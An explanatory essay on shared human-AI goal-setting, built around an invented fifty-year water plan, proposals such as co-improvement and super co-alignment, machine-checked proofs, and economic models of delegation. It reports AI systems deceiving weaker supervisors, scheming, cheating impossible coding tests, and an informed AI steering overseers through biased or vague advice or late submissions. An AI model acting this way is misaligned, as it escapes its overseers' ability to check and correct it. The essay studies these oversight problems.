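# Can people share goal-setting with an AI that foresees far more than they can?

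## What setting goals together with an AI means

In shared goal-setting, people and an artificial intelligence (AI) together choose goals, assess the risks of pursuing them and judge whether the result was a success. Two groups of researchers, one at Meta and one in Beijing, proposed versions of it in 2025. Both wanted to keep people involved in important decisions after AI systems become better than people at most kinds of thinking. But such a system may foresee far more than the people it works with. Those people may then agree to plans they cannot check, and it is unclear what their agreement decides.

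### AI systems and their overseers

An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour comes mostly from training, in which an automatic procedure adjusts the program's numerical parameters, or weights, until its outputs fit a large body of data or score well on some measure. An agent is a model with access to tools, such as a web browser or a company's software, that takes a series of steps towards an objective. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) identifies the ability to act directly on the outside world as the main difference between agents and earlier AI models. Nobody has built a superintelligence, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines as an intellect far beyond human performance in nearly every field of interest.

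Alignment is the work of getting AI systems to pursue goals that match human values or interests. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) calls the problem unsolved because developers still lack a clear method for training models to reliably pursue the intended goals.

The most familiar technique is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate or compare a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and further training pushes the first model towards outputs with high predicted ratings. The first model thus learns to produce what raters approve of, but whether that is also good for them depends on how well they can judge it. For this reason, *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) accepts approval as a training signal only if someone audits it against independent measures of oversight quality.

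An overseer, human or AI, watches an AI's work and can stop or correct it. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) states that human oversight of agents is meaningful only if people can monitor the agents in real time and override their actions where necessary. Casper and colleagues report that leading developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI. The human operators may then struggle to understand and verify the oversight system itself.

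### Choosing goals, assessing risk, judging success

Take a regional government that plans its water system for the next fifty years together with an AI. The AI models rainfall, population, farming, groundwater and the wear on pipes, and it proposes a complete plan: what to build, what to charge, how much each user may draw. The officials have engineers and budget staff of their own, and with their help they can check the plan's predicted effects for the first three years. Beyond year three they can check nothing. (This is an invented case, and a real limit would be blurrier.)

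To choose goals, the officials have to decide what the water system is for and how much of one good they would give up for another. They might care about cheap household water, a secure supply for farms and a river that still runs in August. The officials and their voters have a standing on these questions of value that no forecast can replace. But people rarely choose goals without looking at consequences. Keeping water cheap becomes a less attractive goal once someone points out that it will empty the region's groundwater in year thirty. So the officials also need some understanding of where each goal leads, which only the AI can provide for most of the fifty years.

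Risk assessment involves estimating how a plan could fail, how likely each failure is and how much damage it would do, then deciding whether that danger is worth accepting. The AI may be much better at the estimate, while the decision seems to belong to the people who would live with the damage. But their decision depends on the estimate. A one-in-fifty chance of dry taps in year forty would justify different choices than a one-in-five chance, and the officials have no means of telling which figure is right. At a minimum, they would need to be able to think of failures that the AI left out.

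Even after the facts come in, judging success requires a standard that the parties fixed beforehand and a comparison with what would have happened without the plan. If the reservoirs are full after three years, the plan may have worked or the winters may have been wet. People also need enough independent information to record a failure when the AI reports a success. Most of the officials who agreed to the long-range goals will have retired before anyone can judge the outcome.

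### Between giving orders and taking them

The familiar alternative is for the AI to obey people's commands. The officials would set the goals and limits, and the AI would work out the means. This makes responsibility clear, but the result can be no better than the instructions, and officials cannot write instructions about consequences they have not foreseen. If they do not know that groundwater is at stake, they will not tell the AI to protect it.

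At the opposite end, the AI decides for people. The plan then uses all of the AI's foresight, and nobody loses time on explanations. Weston and Foerster (2025), in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, describe the extreme version as a dystopia in which an "AI overlord" dictates best practices to humans. The problem is that the officials would have to trust that the AI's goals are the right ones, and alignment research cannot yet give them that assurance.

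Shared goal-setting falls between people giving the AI orders and the AI deciding for them, and it can turn into either. If the officials reject everything they cannot verify, they are back to giving orders and can plan only three years ahead. If they accept everything they cannot verify, the AI decides what happens in years four to fifty and their approval is a formality. A proposal for sharing decisions has to explain how people avoid both outcomes.

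### Co-improvement

Meta researchers Jason Weston and Jakob Foerster argue against the goal of self-improving AI, which would do its own research and build better versions of itself with no person involved. They propose co-improvement instead, in which people build the first system and then do the research together with it, so that the AI gets better and the people's own knowledge and abilities grow as well. They expect this to lead to the missing breakthroughs sooner than full automation would, and to leave people more able to see and steer what is going on. Their position paper contains no experiments.

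Its core is a table of the activities that people and AI should share. They first identify problems by defining goals, listing current failures, brainstorming and proposing unexplored directions. They then create benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems with a scoring rule. People and AI agree on what a good test should measure, build it, analyse the results and refine it. Next, they look for new methods, design and run experiments, and study the errors, with the AI handling the large volume of individual cases. They use what they learn in the next round.

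Other entries go beyond routine laboratory work. In safety and alignment, people and AI together develop methods "as well as values, and constitutions", where a constitution is a written set of principles for a model's behaviour. They also design computing infrastructure, turn research into products and write up the results. Another entry covers group research, in which AI helps combine many people's viewpoints, structure their debate and draft a consensus. The last entry is the overall aim of greater intelligence for both people and AI, which Weston and Foerster call co-superintelligence.

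The table has entries that closely match two of the three tasks of shared goal-setting. Problem identification involves choosing goals, while benchmarks and error analysis are used to judge success. The third task, risk assessment, has no entry of its own and would have to happen somewhere under safety and alignment. More importantly, the table repeatedly uses the word "jointly" but includes no procedure for when the person and the AI disagree.

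Weston and Foerster argue that people and AI are currently good at quite different things, so each has something to add. They also expect AI to outpace people "in more and more dimensions", and they accept that success would end in a superintelligence able to improve itself. They still want people to remain a "necessary, but maximally augmented" part of all kinds of decision-making. But human judgment will stay useful only if help from AI improves it about as fast as the decisions get harder, and the paper offers no evidence that it will.

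Some evidence about the present comes from *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), in which Li, Jin and colleagues, including Weston, had a research agent build benchmarks for other research agents. The agent proposed ten tasks, other models attempted them, an AI judge screened the tasks for defects such as impossible requirements, and the agent revised its work over ten rounds. The researchers varied how much direction a person gave at the start. Low scores for the models attempting the tasks are a good result if the tasks are sound, because a test that every model passes measures very little.

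Claude Opus 5, a strong model that played no part in the revisions, scored 98.0 out of 100 on the benchmark that the agent had designed alone. On a benchmark about replies to peer reviewers, it scored 83.1 when a person had given the agent a one-sentence aim, and 65.9 when a person had written a detailed specification and selected the source material. On another, about avoiding research ideas that had already failed, the corresponding scores were 90.7 and 84.4. In a separate test, the researchers continued a stalled run twice, once with three concrete instructions from a person and once without. One of the models in the loop ended at 64.2 with the instructions and 88.1 without them.

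The study is small. Its only autonomous run chose its own subject, which makes it a loose baseline, and the detailed condition combined instructions with curated sources, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. The results are still relevant to shared goal-setting, because a bare statement of the aim added little and most of the benefit came from people who knew the subject well enough to specify how to pursue it. Those people could also read the scores after every round, but the water officials have no such scores for year thirty. Li and colleagues expect the results to change as models improve. For now, they describe choosing which problems are worth making difficult as a judgment "we do not yet know how to delegate".

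Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, doubts that the industry will wait. In *Import AI 437* (2025), he calls co-improvement a sensible goal that may be hard to achieve, and wonders whether its proponents are "grasping for a world that is unlikely to exist". Later figures give him some support. Pistillo and colleagues report that Anthropic's own AI now writes more than 90 percent of the code that enters the company's codebase. Automated monitors there flag roughly 100,000 records of AI activity a week, of which people review about 50. Goal-setting is among the last things that people at the leading companies have kept. They still set the higher-level direction and make the consequential decisions on whether to go ahead. But every step that waits for a person slows the rest, and a company that accepts the delay risks falling behind its competitors.

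### Super co-alignment

Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in the Beijing proposal *Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society*, are more pessimistic about human supervision. They hold that a superintelligence would be so far beyond human oversight that people could not feasibly supervise it directly. Training from human feedback would then fail, because people could no longer give good enough feedback. They also consider it risky to use weaker AI systems to supervise stronger ones, since the stronger system may deceive its supervisor without being detected.

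Zeng and colleagues also object to the aim of current alignment work, which tries to impose human values on AI in one direction only. They see no reason why a superintelligence would or should keep to conventional human values, and they think people's values will have to change too. They therefore propose super co-alignment, in which people and AI shape the values of a common society together over many rounds. Under their initial list of principles, people should respect the privacy of AI and adapt their laws, AI should be altruistic and safe and accept constraints, and both should trust each other.

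The framework has an external part and an internal part. Externally, automated systems would search for cases where an AI's values diverge from human ones, explain them in terms people can follow and correct them, while the "ultimate decision" would remain centred on humans. Internally, developers would give AI a sense of self, the ability to infer what others think and feel, and empathy, so that it cares about human well-being without being told to. Zeng and colleagues want this done early, while people can still control the systems. They concede that skill at reading other minds could also help an AI deceive people, which is why they keep the external part. The experiments they cite for the internal part are early and do not show that trained empathy would survive the growth to superintelligence.

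The timing raises a harder problem. Zeng and colleagues would have people and AI design values together only once AI has reached at least artificial general intelligence, meaning roughly human-level ability across most intellectual work, because they think weaker systems could not take part. Weston and Foerster would have people develop values with AI well before that. Under Zeng and colleagues' proposal, the partnership would begin at about when direct human supervision starts to fail. People would still make the final decision, but they would be losing the ability to examine what they were deciding on and would have to rely on automated evaluation to compensate.

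If people's values change through their dealings with an AI, their later approval is weaker evidence that the AI has served them well, because the AI helped shape the standard they apply. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), which also treats alignment as a two-way process, lists the danger that people will drift from their own ideal values through such interaction. People and the AI would probably not adapt equally, either. Zeng, in *From Safety Redlines to Live in Harmony with AGI*, grants that self-evolving AI adapts more easily than people, whose minds change slowly. These concerns don't make it wrong for people to revise their values, which they do all the time with the help of books and friends, but they do mean that people's agreement at the end is not enough to show that the process was good.

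### Three years out of fifty

The AI in the water office has proposed a plan that begins with repairs to leaking mains, a small price rise and work on a new reservoir. The officials' engineers confirm its predicted effects through year three. A second plan could be identical for those three years but, unlike the first, cut off the farms in year thirty to keep the towns supplied. The officials' checks would give the same result for both plans, so based on those checks they would sign whichever one the AI proposed.

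Weston and Foerster would have the AI improve the officials' understanding until they could take part in the choice. Zeng and colleagues would give the officials automated evaluations and the final decision. Either way, what the officials learn about year thirty comes from an AI, and they cannot check it any better than they could check the plan. This leaves open what would make their agreement count, even though they may hold full legal authority, have thought hard about what their region needs and sincerely agree.

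## Why people cannot check an AI's long-range proposals

The evaluation gap is the difference between what an AI can propose and what the people deciding on its proposals can check. In the water office, the gap appears after year three and has four causes. The AI supplies more material than anyone can read. Its plan relies on chains of cause and effect too long to follow, parts of it may depend on concepts the officials don't have, and the results arrive too late to correct the decision. These causes tend to occur together, but a remedy for one may do nothing for another. Hiring more engineers would let the region read more of the material, but it would still have to wait until year thirty to see the results.

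### Four causes of the gap

Suppose the AI backs its plan with 200,000 pages of model runs, cost tables and pipe surveys. An engineer could understand any of these pages, but ten engineers who each read 100 pages a day would need 200 working days to read them all. A random sample will probably miss a single bad assumption, and if the AI picks the sample, the check depends on the AI choosing well. AI companies have a similar problem with their own agents. Pistillo and colleagues imagine an incident that sets off 5,000 automated warnings, which would take nearly two years to clear at Anthropic's current pace of human review. They expect overloaded reviewers either to approve the work without checking it properly or to hand the reviewing to more AI.

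Even if the officials could read everything, they would struggle to judge long causal chains. A price rise in year two leads some farmers to change crops. The new crops need more water in August, so the farmers drill wells. The groundwater falls, the ground settles, and the mains crack in year nineteen. Each link is easy to understand, but the uncertainty accumulates. If a forecast depends on thirty independent links and each has a 99 percent chance of holding, the chance that they all hold is 0.99³⁰, or about 74 percent. If each has a 95 percent chance, the figure is about 21 percent. Few reviewers can tell a 99 percent link from a 95 percent one, so few can tell whether such a plan is likely to work.

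People may also lack the concepts they need to judge a proposal. A water board in 1840, decades before doctors accepted that microbes cause disease, could have read a full proposal to add chlorine to the town's supply and still concluded that someone wanted to poison the town. An AI's plan might similarly rest on a pattern in rainfall, soil and farm debt that predicts droughts well but that no human science has a name for. The AI could describe the pattern in familiar terms, but officials would then be judging the paraphrase rather than the pattern itself.

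The last cause is delay. If the groundwater runs out in year thirty, the region will already have built its reservoir and arranged its farms and towns around it. Delay also makes it harder to cope with the other three causes, because people who can't follow an expert's reasoning usually rely on seeing how the expert's advice turns out. A weather forecaster builds a record within months, but nobody has a record of successful fifty-year water plans, and the delay makes success hard to measure even afterwards.

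### When checking is easier than finding

A weaker party can sometimes check a stronger one's work with little effort. A hard sudoku may take an hour to solve, but anyone can check the finished grid in a few minutes by confirming that each row, column and box contains every digit from 1 to 9 once. The checker doesn't have to trust the solver or know how the solver found the answer. Computer scientists use this property to define a large class of yes-or-no problems called NP. When the answer to one of these problems is yes, there is evidence that a computer can check in a time that grows only moderately (as a polynomial) with the size of the problem. For many of these problems, nobody knows a way to find the evidence nearly as quickly.

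Parts of the water plan are easy to check, like a completed sudoku. The officials can confirm that the costs add up to the budget and that the reservoir fits on land the region owns. But the AI also claims that its plan is the best one over fifty years, which is much harder to check.

A sales representative has to visit twenty cities and return to the first. She can check that a proposed route is shorter than 2,000 kilometres by adding up twenty distances, but to check that it is the shortest, she has to rule out about 60 quadrillion alternatives. Computers can do this for twenty cities by ruling out most routes in bulk, but nobody knows how to produce a short proof that a route is the shortest for every problem of this kind. More generally, one example is enough to show that a good enough option exists, while showing that an option is the best means ruling out every better alternative.

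For the water plan, the difficulty goes beyond the number of alternatives. Plan p is the best if, for every other plan q,

Σ P(s | p) · U(s) ≥ Σ P(s | q) · U(s),

where s runs over all the possible fifty-year histories of the region, P(s | p) is the probability of a history under plan p, and U(s) is how good that history would be. A computer could verify the arithmetic without settling anything that matters. Nobody can list every q, because someone may always think of a new plan. The probabilities depend on the climate, on farmers and on future politics, for which there is evidence but no proof. And U contains the value judgments that the officials are supposed to bring to the decision.

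The officials could settle for a plan that keeps the taps running in, say, a thousand drought scenarios written by their engineers, and check the plan by running simulations. They could no longer claim to have the best plan, and they would still depend on the simulator and on having thought of the right droughts. They could also look for flaws, since a single cheaper plan with the same results would refute the claim that the AI's plan is best. The proposal to let two AIs debate before a human judge assumes that it is easier to show a flaw than to show that there are none.

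### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

In 2024, the AI researcher Jan Leike drew a related distinction between crisp and fuzzy tasks. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes this distinction as a spectrum. Crisp tasks, at one end, have clear criteria of success, so experts reliably agree on the correct answer. Examples include proving a theorem and writing the code for an experiment. Fuzzy tasks, at the other end, lack such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about whether someone has done them well. An example is deciding what a research paper implies.

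Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise. Nobody can specify exactly what makes a photograph a photograph of a bus, for example, but people recognise one without trouble. Bowkis and colleagues reserve the term "hard-to-supervise" for fuzzy tasks on which human judgment is systematically flawed. Adding reviewers to a panel would average out random mistakes, but it would not correct a bias they all share and would only make the panel more confident.

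In the water office, adding up the repair costs is a crisp task. Whether the new reservoir will spoil the view is a fuzzy question, but the officials can judge it from a drawing. It is much harder for them to judge how far a groundwater model that has matched the last twenty years of measurements can be trusted for the next fifty. They have no reliable instinct about this, and most of the plan depends on it.

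### A proof that nobody has to read

A well-defined task can be very difficult and still have an answer that people can check. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about ninety years, mathematicians had wanted to know whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down, with its speed becoming infinite in a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems and offered a million dollars for a solution. On 8 September 2026 the AI company OpenAI announced, in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), that one of its internal systems had proved that such a breakdown can happen.

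About 10,000 agents worked on the problem and had a proof after 88 hours. According to *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026), they exchanged 2.7 million messages and produced 130 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Pistillo and colleagues at the safety organisation Apollo Research estimate that one person reading full-time would need roughly 3,500 to 4,500 years to read this output.

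But nobody has to read it, because a second model spent another 17 hours writing the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check that each step follows from the ones before. The check applies only to the finished proof, so the agents' discarded attempts don't matter, and the checking program can be far simpler than the system that found the proof. There are ways to cheat, such as using a keyword that lets an unproved step pass or adding an extra axiom to the assumptions, but a reviewer can search for these.

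In early December 2026 the result had still not passed every test. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reports that the Clay Institute said on 11 September that the problem had "apparently been settled" and promised an unhurried review. The institute's rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians before it considers a prize, which OpenAI does not intend to claim. By 20 September *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* had found no announcement that anyone outside OpenAI had compiled the code, audited its axioms and confirmed that it states the Clay problem. UA.News' *Clay Institute has not decided on $1m Riemann hypothesis prize*, which relays a BBC report from early December, says that people have not yet verified the solution as confidently as a more recent proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium problem.

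OpenAI also published a conventional written proof, which does not match the Lean code. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, found a step where the written proof controls a quantity with four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean theorem needs five. They also found a place where the proof and the code use different estimates and different arguments for them. They say the Lean check therefore gives no assurance that the written proof is right, but they do not claim it is wrong. Hansen believes the code does solve the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models may have found two distinct proofs.

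A simpler test by Bastounis and colleagues shows how this can happen. They gave a chatbot a true statement about a cubic polynomial, with a proof that factorised the polynomial incorrectly, and asked for the same argument in Lean. The chatbot corrected the factors and returned a valid proof, which Lean accepted, but the original argument was still wrong. Something similar could happen in the water office, where the officials would read an explanation of the plan in ordinary language. A successful machine check of some formal version would not show that this explanation was sound.

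### Who checks the question

Lean confirms that a proof establishes the statement at the top of the file, but a person still has to confirm that the statement matches the intended question. The official description of the Navier–Stokes problem accepts a breakdown in a fluid stirred by an outside force. OpenAI's proof uses such a force, so it doesn't settle whether a fluid can break down without one. The two questions sound almost the same, and Lean would accept a valid proof of either.

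Checking that an AI has proved the intended statement can be quick when experts have already agreed on the wording. Kim, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Research Superalignment Should Advance Now with Alternating Competence and Conformity Optimization*, illustrated how human oversight fails with a mediocre mathematician supervising an AI that claims to have proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the hypothesis that he had developed with the company's AI, Claude. By his own account, some of the mathematics was beyond him. The proof ran to about 17 million lines of Lean, but by the next day two organisations that maintain Lean and its shared library, Mathlib, had certified the statement and the proof. International Business Times Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann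 Hypothesis* (2026) explains that Mathlib already contained a statement of the hypothesis, so software could confirm that Alpöge had proved that statement.

OpenAI's October result on Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, followed a similar pattern. A committee of five physicists confirmed that the formal statement matched the relevant half of another Millennium problem, and software checked the answer. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that the committee said "we do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page written proof.

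Shared goal-setting would be easier if the officials could also write down what they want and have a machine check that the plan delivers it, but no library contains a formal definition of a good water system. They might begin with "no household loses its supply for more than a day in any year". A plan could satisfy this by drying out the river, so they add a condition to protect the river, and then others for the price of water and the farms. Each condition covers only a danger that somebody has thought of. Mathematicians could also settle their question before anyone had an answer, whereas the officials partly find out what they want by seeing what they would have to give up for it, and they disagree with one another about it. Even with a perfect statement of the goal, a proof could show only that the plan reaches it in a model of the region, and someone would still have to judge the model.

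### Why hard-to-check research resists automation

Alignment research has the same difficulty, with more at stake. Several AI companies hope AI agents will do the research needed to make the next, more capable generation safe. Bowkis and colleagues, of the UK's AI Security Institute, argue that this could produce a convincing but badly mistaken safety assessment, even if no agent is trying to sabotage the work.

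Researchers have to estimate how likely the next agent is to be scheming, meaning that it pursues a hidden objective. They cannot measure this directly, because they would have to put the agent in a position to cause serious harm and see what it does. Instead, they run honesty tests, study deliberately flawed models and examine the model's internal workings. They then have to judge what the results imply about the actual agent, a fuzzy task that is hard to supervise.

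Training on human approval makes an AI's proposals even harder to check, because it removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. Some of the remaining errors may be ones no person would make, so reviewers wouldn't look for them. In one of the paper's examples, an agent names a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals to the model that it is being tested. A sufficiently advanced agent may also use arguments that people can't follow.

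The assessment can also go wrong when every individual study is sound. Suppose ten studies find no danger, and each had a 30 percent chance of missing a real one. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten would miss it is about six in a million. If all ten share one mistaken assumption, the chance could be as high as 30 percent. These numbers are invented, but correlated evidence is a central problem in the paper. The water officials would face the same problem if ten reassuring forecasts all used the same rainfall model.

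Science normally recovers from such mistakes. Nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travels through an invisible medium, the aether, until an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 led them to abandon the idea. Their long-held mistake did little harm. But a company may discover that its AI is dangerous only after deploying it. Bowkis and colleagues conclude that agents would have to do these fuzzy tasks well the first time, and that nobody yet has a reliable way to train them to do so.

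Their argument is conceptual, and the failures they cite from current systems are ones that people caught. Claude Opus 4.7, for instance, tried to cheat the tests on 45 percent of impossible coding tasks. Automation also works better on more clearly defined problems. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) reports progress on ten known failures for which benchmarks or automated audits could score the results, but cautions that this may not carry over to research that is hard to supervise. The two papers are compatible, and the remaining disagreement is over how much of alignment a score can measure. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, says in Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* that there may be no better alternative to automation if AI progress speeds up.

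A bad water plan is easier to correct than a misaligned AI. The region can reverse a bad price schedule in year five, though it may never be able to refill a ruined aquifer. The argument of Bowkis and colleagues therefore applies most strongly to the parts of the plan that nobody can undo.

### The ants' point of view

The strongest case that the gap is conceptual comes from a thought experiment. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Conitzer supposes that ants had managed to align humans with the ants' interests, as the ants understood them. He sets aside whether this is technically possible and asks what success would look like. He answers with seven short memoirs by humans who serve ants.

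In the first case, the humans build bridges for the colony and spear anteaters. They never develop science, because the ants' idea of help doesn't include it, and when a disease kills the colonies, they carry on with their tasks. In the second case, the humans have more freedom and get satisfaction from killing anteaters, so they breed them on enormous farms and release them next to the ants. The ants could not have ruled this out in advance, because they have no concept of an anteater farm, and nobody could explain it to them afterwards.

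The obvious safeguards also fail. If humans may only study the world in their spare time, they identify a deadly fungus but do nothing about it. If they may only give information, they can tell the ants where the food is but can't explain infection. If they may act on their science only in ways the ants would recognise, they can lead infected ants away from the nest but can't use an antifungal, so many colonies collapse.

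In the sixth memoir, the humans must leave the ant hill as it is but may do anything else to protect it. They cover Mars with laboratories and spread through the galaxy, while the ants don't know that other planets exist. In the last memoir, a council tries to work out what ants would want if they understood what humans understand, and decides to send some ants travelling at nearly the speed of light. Conitzer doubts that the council's question has an answer, since an ant that could understand the options would have to be a very different creature.

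The analogy assumes that the gap between AI and people will one day be roughly like the gap between people and ants, and the memoirs don't show that it will. The successors of the 1840 water board learned what a microbe is, which ants cannot do. Conitzer finds it fairly plausible that people could come to understand anything important with enough time, culture and help from AI. But he sees no grounds for confidence, and he points out that quantum physics still defies intuition after a century. This example also supports the other side, because physicists test quantum theory with great precision without an intuitive picture of it.

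The officials have to decide on the plan this year, so it may make little difference to them whether a concept is one that no human could ever understand or one that would take them twenty years to learn.

### Ends without means

One might reply that people don't need to check every means as long as they can judge the ends. A patient can consent to an operation without understanding how the anaesthetic works. She knows that she wants to walk without pain and that the hospital's patients usually can afterwards. On this view, the officials should decide what the water system is for and leave the pumps and pricing formulas to the AI. The antifungal memoir supports this reply, because the ants who insisted on recognising the means lost colonies that they surely wanted to keep.

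Suppose the officials keep their three original goals of cheap water, secure farms and a flowing river. The AI finds a plan that achieves all three for fifty years. The plan saves water by moving farming from forty smallholdings in the upper valley to three large farms downstream. It sets water prices by the hour, using meters that reveal when each family is at home, and its new reservoir covers a village cemetery.

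The plan meets every end as the officials wrote it, since the farms that remain do have a secure supply. But whether to break up a farming community, record people's daily habits or flood their graves depends on what the region values, and the officials left that decision to the AI when they classed it as a matter of means. The patient is in a better position because most of what could go wrong in her operation would harm things she obviously cares about, and surgeons have learned from earlier patients what to warn her about.

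The officials could add smallholdings, privacy and cemeteries to their list once someone had pointed out the effects on them, but a real fifty-year plan would have thousands of other effects. They could instead forbid any change to the things they care about, as the ants did with their hill, but that would rule out every plan that slightly changes one of those things for a large benefit.

The reply holds for much of the plan. Hardly anyone has strong feelings about pipe material or the order of repairs, and the officials lose little by leaving such choices to the AI. But they can't separate these from the choices that raise questions of value unless they know what each would lead to. So the AI would have to sort the choices and tell the officials about the side effects it expected them to care about. If it left out the cemetery, they wouldn't know there was anything to object to.

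## How better knowledge takes control from the person who approves

The officials in the water office can reject any plan, and the AI can't overrule them. But the AI knows what each plan would do over the full fifty years, while the officials don't know for most of that period. Economists have long studied this arrangement in firms and governments, where one person, the principal, makes the final decision and another, the agent, knows the details. An agent can be an employee or a consultant as well as software. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) argues that ordinary exchanges between people and AI already have this structure, because a person delegates a task to a system whose output may differ from what the person intended. Three economic models explain how the better-informed side can gain control while the other side keeps the legal right to decide.

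### Formal and real authority

If a company's directors approve whatever the managers propose, the directors have formal authority (the recognised right to decide), but the managers have real authority (effective control over the decision). *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) models how one party can have formal authority while another has real authority.

In their model, an agent looks through at least three projects for a principal. The projects look alike until someone investigates, and at least one is so bad that nobody would want to choose blindly. The principal has probability E of learning what every project would bring, and the agent has probability e. If the principal knows, she picks her favourite. If only the agent knows, he recommends his own favourite, and she accepts it because she would otherwise have to guess or do nothing. The agent therefore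 has real authority with probability (1 − E)e.

Suppose the officials and the AI are planning next year's pipe repairs. The officials have a 0.6 probability of understanding the options, and the AI has a 0.5 probability because the records of the older pipes are poor. The AI's real authority is the probability that it understands the options and the officials don't, which is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20. For the fifty-year plan, the officials have the same legal powers, but their probability of understanding the options falls to 0.05 and the AI's rises to 0.95, so its real authority is 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.90.

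Those powers also affect the outcome less. In the model, who has formal authority matters only when both sides are informed, because otherwise the informed side gets its way whoever has the right to decide. The probability that both sides are informed is Ee, which is 0.30 for the repairs and less than 0.05 for the fifty-year plan.

The principal's acceptance is also poor evidence that a proposal is good. If her own favourite project would bring her 100, she will accept one that brings her 10 on average as readily as one that brings her 90, because doing nothing brings her zero. This assumes that the agent's favourite is better for her than no project. A badly misaligned AI would break that assumption, and the officials would then be right to refuse its proposal, but they could not tell that they should.

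In one variant of the model, one of the possible projects would harm the principal, and the agent has evidence about it that she can verify. She can refuse to sign until he shows that his proposal isn't the harmful one, so her formal authority is useful to her even when she is uninformed. The officials could likewise refuse to sign until they see proof that the dam wall meets the building code, but they couldn't get proof about the groundwater in year thirty this way, because nobody has any.

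### Attention, initiative and the reasons to explain

E depends partly on how much attention the principal can spare. In the model, a principal with many subordinates learns less about each one's work, and if several principals share the benefits of a project, each may leave the checking to the others. When a decision is urgent, the principal investigates only briefly, or approves without investigating if she trusts the agent enough. Aghion and Tirole add that an agent with a bad project might submit it late to leave her little time to check it, so a late submission could be a warning sign.

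AI companies are under both kinds of pressure. Pistillo and colleagues cite a report from Anthropic that sessions with its AI, Claude, spend around 80 percent of their time waiting for human input, which makes human review look like a major source of delay. They calculate that the few records people at Anthropic review each week cover about one millionth or less of what the company's agents do. Reviewers concentrate on activity that automated monitors have flagged and may learn about the rest in other ways, so this figure isn't E.

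More checking isn't always better for the principal, because an agent who expects her to overrule him has less reason to investigate. Suppose the agent's chance of finding a project is 1 − E, where E is the principal's chance of being informed, and his favourite project is worth 80 percent as much to her as her own. If E is 0.6, she can expect 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.8, or about 73 percent of her best possible result. If E is 0.1, she can expect 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8, or about 75 percent, and she spends less effort investigating. An AI need not lose interest in its work when people overrule it. If it doesn't, the officials can check as much as they have time for without making it investigate less, and the human side is better off than the model implies.

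The model raises a problem for plans to have AI improve people's understanding, because the agent may not benefit from helping the principal understand. Let β be the share of his best possible benefit that the agent receives when the principal's favourite project goes ahead, and let e be his chance of getting his own project through when she can't choose for herself. Each time better information lets her choose, he gains β but gives up e. He therefore benefits from helping her only if β is greater than e, which means her favourite must give him more than half of his best possible benefit when e is 0.5, and more than 95 percent when e is 0.95.

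The more capable an AI becomes, the closer its goals must be to people's before it has a reason to teach them. Weston and Foerster's co-improvement depends on such teaching. Developers could train an AI to explain things even when this doesn't serve its other goals, but they would have to check that the explanations are complete.

### Why biased advice becomes vague

In the first model, an uninformed principal can only accept or decline what the agent proposes. She might instead ask for information and choose for herself. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) studies how much she can learn from an adviser who wants something slightly different. The adviser gives up nothing by sending a message, and the principal cannot verify it, which economists call cheap talk.

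Their standard example can describe the choice of a reservoir's size. Let 0 stand for no reservoir and 1 for the largest that the valley can hold. The best size for the region, θ, is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and only the AI knows it. The officials want to build size θ, while the AI wants θ + b. Each side's loss is the square of the difference between the size built and the size it wanted. Both sides know b, the AI's bias.

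Suppose b = 0.05. If the officials believed exact figures, the AI would add 0.05 to each one. The officials would learn to subtract 0.05, so the AI would add more, and exact figures would soon be worthless. But the AI can still credibly report a broad range. With this bias it can send three messages, in effect "below 0.13", "between 0.13 and 0.47" and "above 0.47". The officials then build the midpoint of the reported range: 0.07, 0.30 or 0.73.

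These boundaries hold because the AI gains nothing by reporting the wrong range. If the best size is 0.47, the AI wants about 0.52, which is halfway between 0.30 and 0.73, so it is indifferent between the two messages. For any smaller θ in the middle range, it prefers the honest message. The ranges are wider at the top because the officials have most reason to doubt an adviser that prefers large reservoirs when it says they need a large one. In general, N messages are possible only if 2N(N − 1)b is less than 1. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) repairs incorrect statements in the original proof, but the result still holds.

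The officials' average loss with this advice is about 0.016. With no advice they would build size 0.5 every time and lose 0.083 on average. If they let the AI decide, it would always build 0.05 too much, for a loss of only 0.0025. The officials therefore do about six times better by giving up the decision than by keeping it and asking for advice. The comparison changes as b grows:

| Bias b | Messages available | Average loss if the officials decide after advice | Average loss if the AI decides |
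|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.016 | 0.0025 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.031 | 0.010 |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.061 | 0.040 |
| 0.30 | 1 | 0.083 | 0.090 |

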